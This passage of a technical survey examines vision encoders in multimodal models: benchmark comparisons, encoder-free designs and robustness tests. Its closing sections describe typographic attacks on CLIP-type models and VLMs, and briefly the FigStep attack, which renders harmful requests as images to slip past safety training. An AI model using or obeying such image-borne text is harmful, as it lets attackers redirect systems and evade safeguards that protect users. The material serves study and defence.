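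The MLP projector, with 27 million parameters, beat the linear one, with 13.5 million, by 0.9 points. Regularising the encoder helped twice as much, adding 1.8 points on average and 3.1 on documents. The regularisation combined DropPath, which skips parts of the network at random during training, with LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's contribution by learned factors.

Unfreezing the language model added only 0.2 points, and the scores on documents and photographs fell a little. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, since the table gives one result per setting. Training on all 70 million examples brought the average to 82.2. After this tuning, the last remaining layer was best for every kind of task, including finding the object that a phrase describes, which the training data had no examples of.

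### Encoders compared under one protocol

The next table uses the same fixed protocol, with every encoder frozen and producing 1,024 tokens per image. The first figure in each cell is for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the second is for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

| Encoder (parameters) | Documents | Photographs | Captions (CIDEr) | Finding objects | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-lang (1.7 billion) | 72.4 / 72.9 | 78.1 / 77.9 | 120.1 / 118.9 | 71.3 / 72.1 | 58.0 / 60.4 |
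| PE-core (1.9 billion) | 60.8 / 64.8 | 73.3 / 75.2 | 112.5 / 113.1 | 66.6 / 70.5 | 52.0 / 57.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (0.4 billion) | 63.3 / 66.3 | 77.9 / 77.9 | 117.4 / 117.1 | 69.6 / 70.5 | 55.8 / 55.9 |
| InternViT 2.5 (5.5 billion) | 59.9 / 64.2 | 75.5 / 76.4 | 115.0 / 117.6 | 68.0 / 72.8 | 49.6 / 56.1 |
| AIMv2 (2.7 billion) | 48.9 / 66.0 | 73.0 / 77.9 | 115.7 / 119.2 | 36.1 / 67.6 | 54.6 / 56.3 |
| DINOv2 (1.1 billion) | 30.0 / 31.3 | 61.0 / 61.0 | 109.4 / 110.1 | 64.9 / 69.3 | 49.5 / 54.3 |

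The protocol uses the same language model, projector design, training data and training order for every encoder. It also takes features from each encoder's best layer, so PE-core's poor last layer does not lower its score. It can't control for what the encoders learned beforehand, and PE-lang's lead is largest on documents, which its earlier training had covered.

Bolya and colleagues write that PE-lang also outperforms all the other encoders with Qwen, but this is true only for documents and video. On photographs it tied with SigLIP 2, which has a quarter of its parameters, and with AIMv2. AIMv2 was slightly ahead on captions, and InternViT was slightly ahead on finding objects.

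The smaller version of PE-lang, with about 300 million parameters, averaged 71.1 on documents when paired with Llama, 1.3 points below the large version. For reading text, an encoder's size evidently matters much less than whether it was trained to read text.

Comparisons of complete models are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. Bolya and colleagues compared PLM, which combines PE-lang with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with open VLMs of similar size from 2024 and early 2025. PLM averaged 88.4 on documents, against 87.2 for InternVL3 and 86.6 for Qwen2-VL. They write that PLM outperformed every other model, but it scored lower than InternVL3 on charts (85.5 against 86.6) and on VideoMME, a general video test (58.3 against 66.3).

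### Different pictures, similar embeddings

A VLM can fail on a question that people find easy because its encoder hardly distinguishes pictures that differ in the detail needed to answer it. Shengbang Tong and colleagues made this failure well known in 2024 with *Eyes Wide Shut?* They searched for pairs of photographs to which CLIP gave nearly identical embeddings and DINOv2 gave clearly different ones, then wrote questions about the visible difference, such as which way an animal is facing. People answered nearly all of the questions correctly, but the VLMs in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, failed on most pairs.

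Contrastive training is likely to produce pairs of visibly different images with similar embeddings, since a caption such as "a dog in the snow" fits a dog facing either way. Tong and colleagues selected such pairs by their global embeddings, but a VLM usually receives patch tokens. The tokens may still differ where the dog's head is, even if the global embeddings do not, in which case the language model is partly responsible for the VLM's errors on these pairs.

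If contrastive and self-supervised encoders miss different things, combining them should help. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2026 when they built the large intermediate model for their small encoders. They put each encoder in the same kind of VLM and measured accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. PE-core scored 56.9% and DINOv3 scored 53.9%. A model that had learned from both scored 59.2%, and one that had also learned from PE-lang scored 60.4%. Adding SigLIP 2 as the third teacher in place of PE-lang lowered the score to 54.2%, and it had also lowered the score on TextVQA.

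### Telling encoder errors from language-model errors

Changing the language model while keeping the encoder can help locate the cause of an error. On ChartQA, a test about charts, the system with AIMv2 scored 40.5 with Llama and 76.7 with Qwen. AIMv2's tokens must have contained the information needed to read the charts, which the system with Llama had not learned to use. With DINOv2, the system scored 19.6 with Llama and 21.7 with Qwen. Failure with both language models makes the encoder the likelier cause, though it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

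Zhu and colleagues report the opposite test, in which the language model stays fixed and the encoder changes. Their smallest encoder has 6 million parameters and their standard one has 86 million. The systems using these encoders scored 69.5 and 69.7 on ScienceQA, a set of school-level science questions with pictures, but 42.0 and 50.4 on TextVQA. The language model evidently answers much of ScienceQA from what it already knows, so a wrong answer there is weak evidence about the encoder.

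A more direct check is to take the picture away. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured how well a model predicts the same text under three conditions: with the real image, with the image cut into 32-pixel squares and shuffled, and with a plain grey image of the same size. They define two quantities from the resulting losses:

Global information = L(grey) − L(shuffled)

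Layout information = L(shuffled) − L(real)

A model gains global information from colours, textures and fragments of shapes, regardless of their position, and layout information from how they are arranged. Reading depends on layout information because shuffled letters no longer spell anything.

One study trained a language model of 323 million parameters with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder in front of it. On documents, the loss was 1.75 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) with a grey image, 1.62 with a shuffled one and 0.92 with the real one. The global information was therefore 0.13 nats, the drop in loss from grey to shuffled, and the layout information was 0.70 nats, the drop from shuffled to real.

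The grey image also shows how much a model can guess. Ge and colleagues looked at the digits in answers about documents and found that the model's first choice was right 62.4 per cent of the time with a grey image and 89.9 per cent with the real one. The model was given the correct earlier part of the answer, which makes guessing easier. Even so, the 89.9 per cent alone would greatly overstate the contribution of vision, which added 27.5 points.

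In the same experiment, layout information on documents rose from 0.10 to 0.70 during training, although the frozen encoder's output for each page never changed. The early errors therefore occurred because the projector and the language model failed to use what the encoder already supplied. Luan and colleagues had found something similar in video, where a simple classifier could detect changes of speed from Qwen's internal vectors more often than the model could report them.

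### Models with no pretrained encoder

Some developers leave out the encoder so that the model doesn't inherit its gaps. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this design from Fuyu, released by Adept in 2023, through EVE to NEO, which came closer to the performance of VLMs with encoders. Recent examples include Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter model, described earlier, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling's smaller version cuts an image into squares of 40 by 40 pixels and passes the 4,800 colour values of each through a four-layer network to make one token of 4,096 numbers, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). The full-size model also uses a four-layer network, as Raschka notes in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, and then processes images, audio and text in the same layers.

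Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* makes a commercial case for doing without a separate encoder, which adds delay and uses memory. It reports that the 12-billion-parameter model performs nearly as well as Google's 26-billion-parameter model in less than half the memory. Most of that saving must come from the smaller language model, because the encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models has only 550 million parameters. The delay may be the better argument, since the language model must wait for a separate encoder to finish.

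The disadvantage of removing the encoder is that the language model has to learn to process images from scratch. Ge and colleagues trained the same 323-million-parameter model without the encoder, using one matrix to turn each 32×32-pixel square into a token. The table compares how much layout information, in nats, the two versions had after 40 billion training tokens.

| Kind of image | No encoder | Frozen SigLIP 2 |
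|---|---|---|
| Photographs with captions | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Charts | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| General questions | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Documents | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Science figures | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Screenshots | 0.03 | 0.70 |

With shuffled images, the two versions had nearly the same loss on every kind of image except charts, where the one with the encoder did slightly worse. SigLIP 2 therefore contributed almost entirely information about how the picture is arranged, and above all the ability to read. On the digits in document answers, the image improved results by 27.5 points with the encoder and by at most 3.4 without it.

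On a version with 158 million parameters, Ge and colleagues tried three substitutes for the pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. They roughly doubled the training on documents, halved the patch width, and added a network with SigLIP 2's design but random weights. None of these raised the layout information on documents above that of the plain model. The random network trained for only 8 billion tokens, so it might have caught up later. Over that stretch, though, the advantage came from SigLIP 2's earlier training and not from having a separate encoder. This fits an earlier study they cite, in which models with and without an encoder did equally well when both started from random weights.

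A larger study suggests that the disadvantage shrinks with scale. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched models of 11 sizes, with and without a SigLIP 2 encoder, and fitted the loss on image-and-text data to a curve:

L = E + K C^(−γ)

*C* is the amount of computation, *E* is the lowest loss the data allow, and *K* is a constant. The exponent γ was 0.378 without an encoder and 0.300 with one. Increasing the computation tenfold therefore removes 58 per cent of the loss above *E* without an encoder and 50 per cent with one.

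At the largest budget in the fit, the models without an encoder still needed about 1.6 times as much computation as those with one to reach the same loss. Extending the curves suggests that the two would need equal computation at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, with an 80 per cent interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². Chen and colleagues estimate that Moonshot AI used about 10²⁵ operations to train Kimi K2.5, over a thousand times that amount.

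That crossover lies outside the range they measured, and it assumes that the encoder stays the same size and that both kinds of model approach the same lowest loss. It is also an average over subjects. Science figures come close to parity within the measured range, while documents, screenshots and captions catch up much later. Ge and colleagues make the more basic objection that the loss can fall without the model using the image. Two of their runs reached nearly the same loss, 1.433 and 1.432, but one had 0.04 nats of layout information on documents and the other 0.07.

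Chen and colleagues also gave their models 11 standard tests, with three solved examples before each question. At the largest size, the model with an encoder averaged 57.7 and the one without it 51.2. Across the six sizes, the encoder added 19 points on DocVQA but only about one on CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations and distance. The models without an encoder scored higher on CV-Bench at two sizes. A contrastive encoder may help little with these skills because matching images to captions seldom rewards them. However, CV-Bench scores jump by several points from one size to the next, so the small difference could be noise.

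Full-scale released models show that a model can learn to read without a pretrained encoder. Ge and colleagues applied their measure to 19 public checkpoints. On documents, three models without pretrained encoders, Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL, had between 0.53 and 0.76 nats of layout information, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. Mono-InternVL rose from 0.27 after its first stage of training to 0.72 in its final release. These three models were trained on far more data than Ge and colleagues' own models, and NEO and Mono-InternVL started from a trained language model, so the comparison doesn't identify what closed the gap.

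Within Google's Gemma 4 family, models with an encoder still do better than the 12-billion-parameter model, which has none. Given about 260 image tokens each, the 26-billion-parameter model, which has an encoder, had 0.20 nats more layout information than the 12-billion one. The 12-billion model also scored lower on converting documents to text than a model of about 4.5 billion parameters that has an encoder. Moonshot AI kept an encoder of about 0.4 billion parameters in Kimi K3, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). A pretrained encoder remains the cheaper choice for a developer with a modest budget whose users need to read documents. The case for leaving out the encoder is stronger for a laboratory already training a very large model on images and text together.

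## Accuracy on difficult and unfamiliar photographs

Everyday photographs can show objects at odd angles, in poor light and in places that rarely appear in training images. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the difference between a model's training images and the images it is used on later. They measure its effect mostly with variants of ImageNet, whose standard test has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes.

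### Six variations on ImageNet

Of these test sets, ImageNet-V2 differs least from the original ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could and keeping the same classes and main source, Flickr. When a model loses accuracy on them, the cause is small differences in which pictures people picked.

ObjectNet varies the pose and setting of objects. Paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions on how to turn the object, where to stand and which room to use, so a chair may lie on its back on a bed. The set has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

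Two more test sets use other media instead of photographs. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes, which keep an object's outline but lose its colour and most of its texture.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs on which an earlier network failed. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), its makers gathered pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sources such as Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist, and kept a picture only if ResNet-50 models gave the right class a probability below 15 per cent. People label about 90 per cent of the photographs correctly.

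ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of computer-generated corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ordinary ImageNet test photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Because each photograph can also be tested undamaged, a drop in accuracy must come from the corruption.

### PE and SigLIP 2, test by test

PE's report covers all of these sets except ImageNet-C. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for three sizes of PE and the SigLIP 2 models that Bolya and colleagues compared with them. Each model is labelled by the number of parameters in its vision encoder. The last row is the mean of the other five tests.

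| Test set | PE, 0.1 billion | SigLIP 2, 0.1 billion | PE, 0.3 billion | SigLIP 2, 0.3 billion | PE, 1.9 billion | SigLIP 2, 1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.4 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| ObjectNet, 113 classes | 71.9 | 73.6 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 62.4 | 55.0 | 89.0 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 90.5 |
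| ImageNet-R | 88.7 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 66.1 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| Reported average | 73.2 | 73.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| Average without ImageNet-A | 75.4 | 76.8 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

The 86.6 average includes ordinary ImageNet, which involves no distribution shift, but leaving it out barely changes the averages for the largest models. PE's becomes 86.8 and SigLIP 2's becomes 86.5.

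PE's lead in the average comes entirely from ImageNet-A. Without that test, the two largest models tie at 85.4, and SigLIP 2 is ahead at both smaller sizes. In Bolya and colleagues' own results, SigLIP 2 is also ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch at every size, though by only 0.1 and 0.9 points at the largest. This contradicts their claim that PE outperforms every other contrastive model on all zero-shot tasks.

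### Size, resolution and ImageNet-A

PE's accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 62.4 per cent for the smallest model in the table to 92.6 per cent for the largest, a fivefold reduction in its error rate. Its error rate on ordinary ImageNet falls by only a third, from 21.6 to 14.6 per cent.

Besides having fewer parameters, the smallest model splits its 224-pixel images into 196 patches, about a fifth as many as the largest uses. It also trained on 58 billion samples, about two thirds as many as the largest.

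Resolution alone can have a large effect on ImageNet-A accuracy. When the team added the final 336-pixel stage to its 300-million-parameter trial model, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ImageNet-A and by 0.5 on ImageNet. All the recipe changes together raised the trial model's accuracy by 14.5 points on ImageNet-A and by 2.4 on ImageNet.

A very large encoder does not guarantee a high score either. EVA, a CLIP-type model with 17.5 billion parameters, scored 88.9 on ImageNet-A with 336-pixel images, while the PE model with 0.3 billion parameters scored 89.0 at the same image size. However, Meta distilled the smaller PE from the largest PE, which alone raised its ImageNet-A score from 85.6 to 88.9. The smaller models in the table thus contain some of what the largest one learned, and without distillation the effect of size would look even larger.

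### What the scores hide

Accuracy depends on how many answers a model can choose from. The standard robustness test on ObjectNet uses only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. When Bolya and colleagues used all 313 classes, accuracy fell from 88.2 to 79.0 per cent for the largest PE model and from 88.0 to 78.1 per cent for the largest SigLIP 2 model. Including the full ObjectNet would lower PE's average across the benchmarks from 86.6 to 85.0 per cent.

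The team argues that the usual subset rewards models for knowing ImageNet's classes. That may be part of the explanation, but adding options makes any classification test harder, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

The same effect makes it misleading to compare the rows of the table with one another. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have 200 classes each, and testers normally let the model choose only among those, which makes the task easier. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with all 1,000 classes and with only the 200 in ImageNet-R. The largest DINOv2 scored 86.7 per cent with 1,000 classes and 97.3 with 200, and a ResNet-50 scored 80.0 and 93.8. PE would probably also reach about 97 per cent on ordinary photographs of those 200 classes, so its 96.5 on ImageNet-R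 would be almost no loss. It does not mean that PE classifies paintings more accurately than photographs.

The wording of the class descriptions may also raise accuracy. PE's classifier averages the embeddings of dozens of phrases per class. The phrases come from InternVL and include "a sketch of a", "the embroidered", "a tattoo of a" and "the origami", each followed by the class name. Several of them describe the kinds of picture in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so a developer who uses a single plain phrase may get lower scores.

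Bolya and colleagues also ran every test twice, once cropping each picture to a central square and once squashing the whole picture into a square. They reported the better result for each model and test. They did this for all the models they evaluated themselves, so the procedure is fair to those competitors, but choosing the setting by its test score can only raise the reported scores.

### Difficult for which network?

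ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, mislabelled them. Suppose two networks each label 80 per cent of photographs correctly, and someone collects all the photographs that the first one gets wrong. The first network scores zero on the collection. If the second network's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would score 80 per cent. Real networks share many mistakes, so the second would score below 80 per cent, but the collection would still be unusually hard for the first.

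A high score on ImageNet-A therefore shows that a model has overcome the failures of an older network. PE's 92.6 per cent is above the roughly 90 per cent that people achieve. It is also above PE's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, though partly because ImageNet-A has fewer classes. The test has little room left to separate the best encoders. A new collection of PE's failures would show what is hard for PE, and PE would score near zero on it at first, as ResNet-50 did on ImageNet-A.

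Whether an image is unfamiliar also depends on what the model was trained on. ImageNet-R was a real shift for networks that had learned only from ImageNet photographs. PE and SigLIP 2 learned from billions of web images, which include paintings, cartoons and toys with captions that name the subject. The ETH results fit this explanation. Between ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 lost 56.5 per cent of its accuracy, the largest DINOv2 lost 17.9 per cent and a large SigLIP 2 model lost only 4.0 per cent. On ImageNet-C, DINOv2 lost less than SigLIP 2, with average losses of 9.6 and 16.7 per cent respectively. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that web collections contain artistic images but few pictures with the noise, blur and weather effects of ImageNet-C.

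Some photographs remain hard even for web-trained encoders. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of objects in homes around the world, many of them poor. Bolya and colleagues report an accuracy of 62.3 per cent on it for the largest PE and 59.3 per cent for the largest SigLIP 2. The largest PE scored 10 points higher than the smallest on Dollar Street and 30 points higher on ImageNet-A. The rooms and objects in Dollar Street may be rarer on the web than the animals and everyday scenes in ImageNet-A, so training on more web images of the same kind may help less.

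### Thirty-six models and six kinds of change

Zimmerli and colleagues asked whether more training data makes a model more robust. Their 36 models had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. PE was not among them. They used six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- circles laid over the picture at four levels of opacity;
- grids of polygons laid over the picture in seven versions;
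- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background;
- ImageNet-C;
- ImageNet-R.

Nobody computed any of these changes to defeat a particular model, although the paper calls them attacks.

The measure is the attack success rate, the share of images labelled correctly at first that the model gets wrong after the change. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly and then gets 80 of those 800 wrong, the rate is 10 per cent. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C the team approximated it from overall accuracy:

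attack success rate ≈ (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on changed images) / accuracy on clean images

The approximation is too low when a change also corrects some of the model's earlier mistakes. If the model corrected its answers on 20 of the 200 photographs it first got wrong, its number of correct answers would fall only from 800 to 740, and the approximation would give 7.5 per cent. The team compared both versions on 19 changes for which it had the original pictures, and found that the approximation was 3.1 points too low on average.

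The next table shows some of the models. Rates are in per cent, and lower is better.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training images (millions) | Average of six | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 1.2 | 47.5 | 39.3 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2, smallest | 23 | 142 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 40.7 |
| DINOv2, largest | 1,140 | 142 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| SwinV2-L | 198 | 14 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 29.7 |
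| CLIP EVA02-L | 428 | 2,000 | 18.5 | 15.4 | 6.3 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 1,136 | 22,000 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 4.0 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 2,920 | 22,256 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 15.1 |

The largest DINOv2 had the lowest average, 10.3 per cent, although it was trained on less than a hundredth as many images as SigLIP 2. Two of the six categories are overlays, and the models differ most on these, followed closely by ImageNet-R. At the highest opacity, the circles made ResNet-50 fail on 99.6 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly, DINOv2 on 26.6 per cent and SwinV2, a Microsoft design from 2021, on 12.2 per cent. An average without the overlays would rank some models differently.

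Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the average rate to the number of training images and then, separately, to the number of parameters:

rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(images)

rate = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(parameters)

A tenfold increase in images is associated with a 3.2-point drop in the rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a 13.4-point drop. On the trend line for images, the expected rate falls only from 36 per cent at 1.2 million images to 23 per cent at 22 billion.

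Larger models usually train on larger collections, and across these 36 models the correlation between the two is 0.59. The line for data therefore takes credit for some of the effect of size, and the reverse. The team also fitted both together:

rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

The effect of size barely changes, but that of data shrinks to less than half a point for each tenfold increase.

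Comparing models within one family lets us check these fits while holding one factor constant. All the DINOv2 models learned from the same 142 million images. The largest has 50 times the parameters of the smallest and a rate 22.3 points lower, or about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, which agrees with both fits. The amount of training data seems to matter more than the joint fit implies. Two CLIP models of the same size, trained on data that Meta selected with the MetaCLIP method, had average rates of 27.1 with 400 million images and 24.3 with 2.5 billion, a drop of about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in data.

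The kind of images and the training method can matter more than the number of images. Two CLIP models of that size each trained on 2 billion images, but one had a rate of 24.0 and the other, EVA02-L, had a rate of 18.5. Zimmerli and colleagues credit EVA02-L's mixture of data sources, but the two models also differ in design and early training. PaliGemma, a Google VLM, was the largest model in the study and trained on the most images, yet its average rate was about the same as the smallest DINOv2's.

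The study's slopes are uncertain, partly because its parameter counts for CLIP and SigLIP models include the text encoder. For example, the ETH table lists SO400 at 1.1 billion parameters, while Bolya and colleagues list its vision encoder at 0.4 billion. The models also classified images in different ways. CLIP models compared images with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name, while others had classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, which gives them an advantage on changed copies of ImageNet photographs.

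The set-up may have lowered SigLIP 2's scores in particular. The 224-pixel base model labelled only 69.2 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly in the Zurich tests, compared with 78.2 per cent in Meta's. Its attack success rate counts only the images it labelled correctly before the attack. If those were the easiest ones, the rate makes the model look more robust than it is.

### People and models on masked pictures

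Zimmerli and colleagues also compared models with six people, who sorted pictures into ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes without a time limit. At each of four opacity levels, the participants saw 25 random pictures overlaid with the polygon grid that had misled several models most often. Five models did the same task on the full set from which those pictures came. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of these models, with opacity on a scale from 0 to 255.

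| Opacity of the mask | People | DINOv2, medium | CLIP, medium | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 64 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 89.3 | 99.1 |
| 96 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 52.1 | 97.4 |
| 128 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 69.1 | 26.2 | 87.2 |

The paper concludes that people were more robust at every level, but the figures support this only for the strongest mask. At opacity 64 two of the four models beat the people, and at 96 the ResNet-50 trained on masks still did.

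The human scores are also imprecise. Six people each judged 25 pictures per level, making 150 judgements, so the difference between 97.3 and 96.0 per cent is two answers. At the strongest mask, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points. The gap of six or seven points there between people and the best models tested is probably real, but the experiment left out the strongest models. With this mask and all 1,000 classes to choose from, the medium DINOv2 mislabelled 60.2 per cent of the images it had first labelled correctly, and the largest DINOv2 only 18.3 per cent.

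The last column shows how much a model can gain by training on the kind of change it will be tested on. The team trained a ResNet-50 for three more epochs (passes through the training images), with masks over half of the images. The model then coped with polygons of other shapes, numbers and sizes, but did worse when the colours of the mask changed. Variants trained on more colours coped better with new ones. The retrained models were also less accurate on clean photographs, scoring 75 to 77 per cent on ImageNet, down from 80.

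### Beyond naming the object

A VLM has to do more with a photograph than name its subject. Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on classification, segmentation and question answering, with ImageNet-A photographs as one of the test conditions. SigLIP 2 models did best overall. They kept more of their accuracy than CLIP models did in classification and segmentation, and stayed comparatively stable when answering questions.

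The question-answering results are weak evidence about the encoders alone, because the team tested SigLIP 2 inside PaliGemma 2, a recent VLM, and CLIP inside an older system with a much simpler language component. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers about the ImageNet-A photographs, and another automatic system drew the outlines for segmentation. These tools may make more mistakes than usual on photographs chosen for their difficulty, and any mistakes they make become part of the answer key.

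None of those tests covered blur, noise or weather. PaliGemma's results on ImageNet-C offer some evidence of how much these degrade a VLM's features. Zimmerli and colleagues froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its features. The classifier lost 11.0 per cent of its accuracy at the mildest level of damage and 57.5 per cent at the most severe. For the largest DINOv2 model, the losses were 3.3 and 19.0 per cent. These figures do not measure how often PaliGemma would answer questions about blurred pictures wrongly, because its language model might use the features better or worse than a simple classifier does.

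Jia and colleagues also used an image generator to make difficult pictures of animals from short prompts, such as one for green dogs in clothes stretching in fog. A search program kept the prompts whose pictures most often misled a classifier, combined and altered them, and repeated this for eight generations. CLIP models chose the right animal from ten options for only 38.3 per cent of the final pictures. The search also favoured pictures that matched a plain description of the animal, but a CLIP model judged the match, so some pictures may be poor drawings that people would also misidentify.

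Six of the 22 models were "robust" versions of CLIP, which other researchers had trained to resist adversarial perturbations. This training made them less accurate than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.2 per cent.

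## Written words in the image that mislead the encoder

Sticking a paper label that reads "iPod" on an apple can make CLIP classify a photo of the apple as an iPod. This is a typographic attack, in which words placed in a scene or image lead the model to the wrong answer. The attacker needs only pen and paper, and no access to the model.

### Why contrastive training teaches reading

Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture. A photograph of a shop front captioned "Lunch at Rosa's Bakery" may show the bakery's name on its sign. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, several captions may fit a picture of a shop front, but probably only one contains the name on the sign, so an encoder that can read the sign gets a lower contrastive loss. Training on this loss pulls the image's embedding towards the embedding of a word in the caption, whether that word names an object or is printed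 on it.

The embedding of the labelled apple is therefore close to the embeddings of both words. Suppose its similarity is 0.25 to "apple" and 0.30 to "iPod". At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax exponents are 25 and 30, and "iPod" gets a probability of 0.993. The small difference in similarity produces a probability near 1, even though the image embedding is still close to "apple".

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated the effect in CLIP. One neuron in CLIP's vision encoder responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Given a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5 per cent to "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat". If the temperature was 0.01, a similarity gap of about 0.06 is enough to produce that ratio. The Decoder's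 *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a poodle that CLIP took for a piggy bank because the picture contained dollar signs.

Zero-shot classification allows only one class name per image, so CLIP cannot label a picture "an apple with a note on it". These errors therefore do not prove that the encoder failed to represent the apple or the meerkat.

### Handwritten notes on real objects

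*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the pictures with different phones. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words or phrases, including traffic terms such as "no left turn". A second version covers the writing with the note's colour, and a third puts the same word back in a digital font. The model chooses between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and a lower score means that it usually chooses the written word.

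Handwritten words in the image lowered accuracy by 26 points on average across 99 image-text encoders, and digital words lowered it by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a reliable substitute for handwritten notes. Among encoders that did well on pictures without added words, the handwritten and digital versions had the same outcome about 85 per cent of the time. But digital words misled the encoders more often, so a test that uses only them would overstate the effect of handwriting.

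Training data made a large difference. Ten encoders of the same design, trained on different collections, scored between 68.4 and 91.8 per cent on the handwritten notes. The encoder trained on one collection, CommonPool, scored 88.7 per cent when the data was unfiltered, but only 71.2 per cent when the data was filtered to keep pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as well matched. CLIP probably gives high scores to pictures that contain the words of their captions, so the filter may have favoured examples that teach an encoder to read. The test does not measure how well each encoder reads, and some of the higher-scoring ones may simply read badly.

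Encoders with smaller patches tended to be more vulnerable. Among models trained on the same two billion pairs, one with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7 per cent and one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2. Three of the four models with 14-pixel patches scored between 61.9 and 63.0, but the fourth and largest scored 70.9, so patch size is only part of the explanation. Smaller patches probably preserve the shapes of letters better, which is also why a document reader needs them. The number of parameters did not noticeably correlate with the accuracy lost.

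### The language model's part

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested complete VLMs by asking what a picture shows and offering the same two answers. All the LLaVA models in the table use the CLIP encoder in the first row. Scores are percentages.

| System | Writing covered | Handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP encoder alone | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8 billion | 98.1 | 39.5 |
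| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The encoder alone followed the written word about two thirds of the time, but the largest LLaVA model named the object 84.9 per cent of the time. The patch tokens must therefore have contained enough information about the object, and the stronger language model made better use of it. Larger models did not always do better, however. Gemma 3 did worse at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, and a 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 71.0 per cent, below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

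Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had ranked as safer in their test, keeping the same language model and training method. Robustness did not clearly improve, and general performance fell. They call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that developers cannot assume an encoder with a better typographic score will make the whole system more robust.

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that telling a VLM to ignore text in the image improved its accuracy. This instruction helps only when the answer does not depend on the text.

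Text in an image can also work as an instruction. *QuISE* (2026) cites FigStep, an attack that turns harmful requests into pictures of text to get past safety training aimed at typed requests. An encoder that encodes the text perfectly does not prevent this, because the failure is in how the language model responds to the text.

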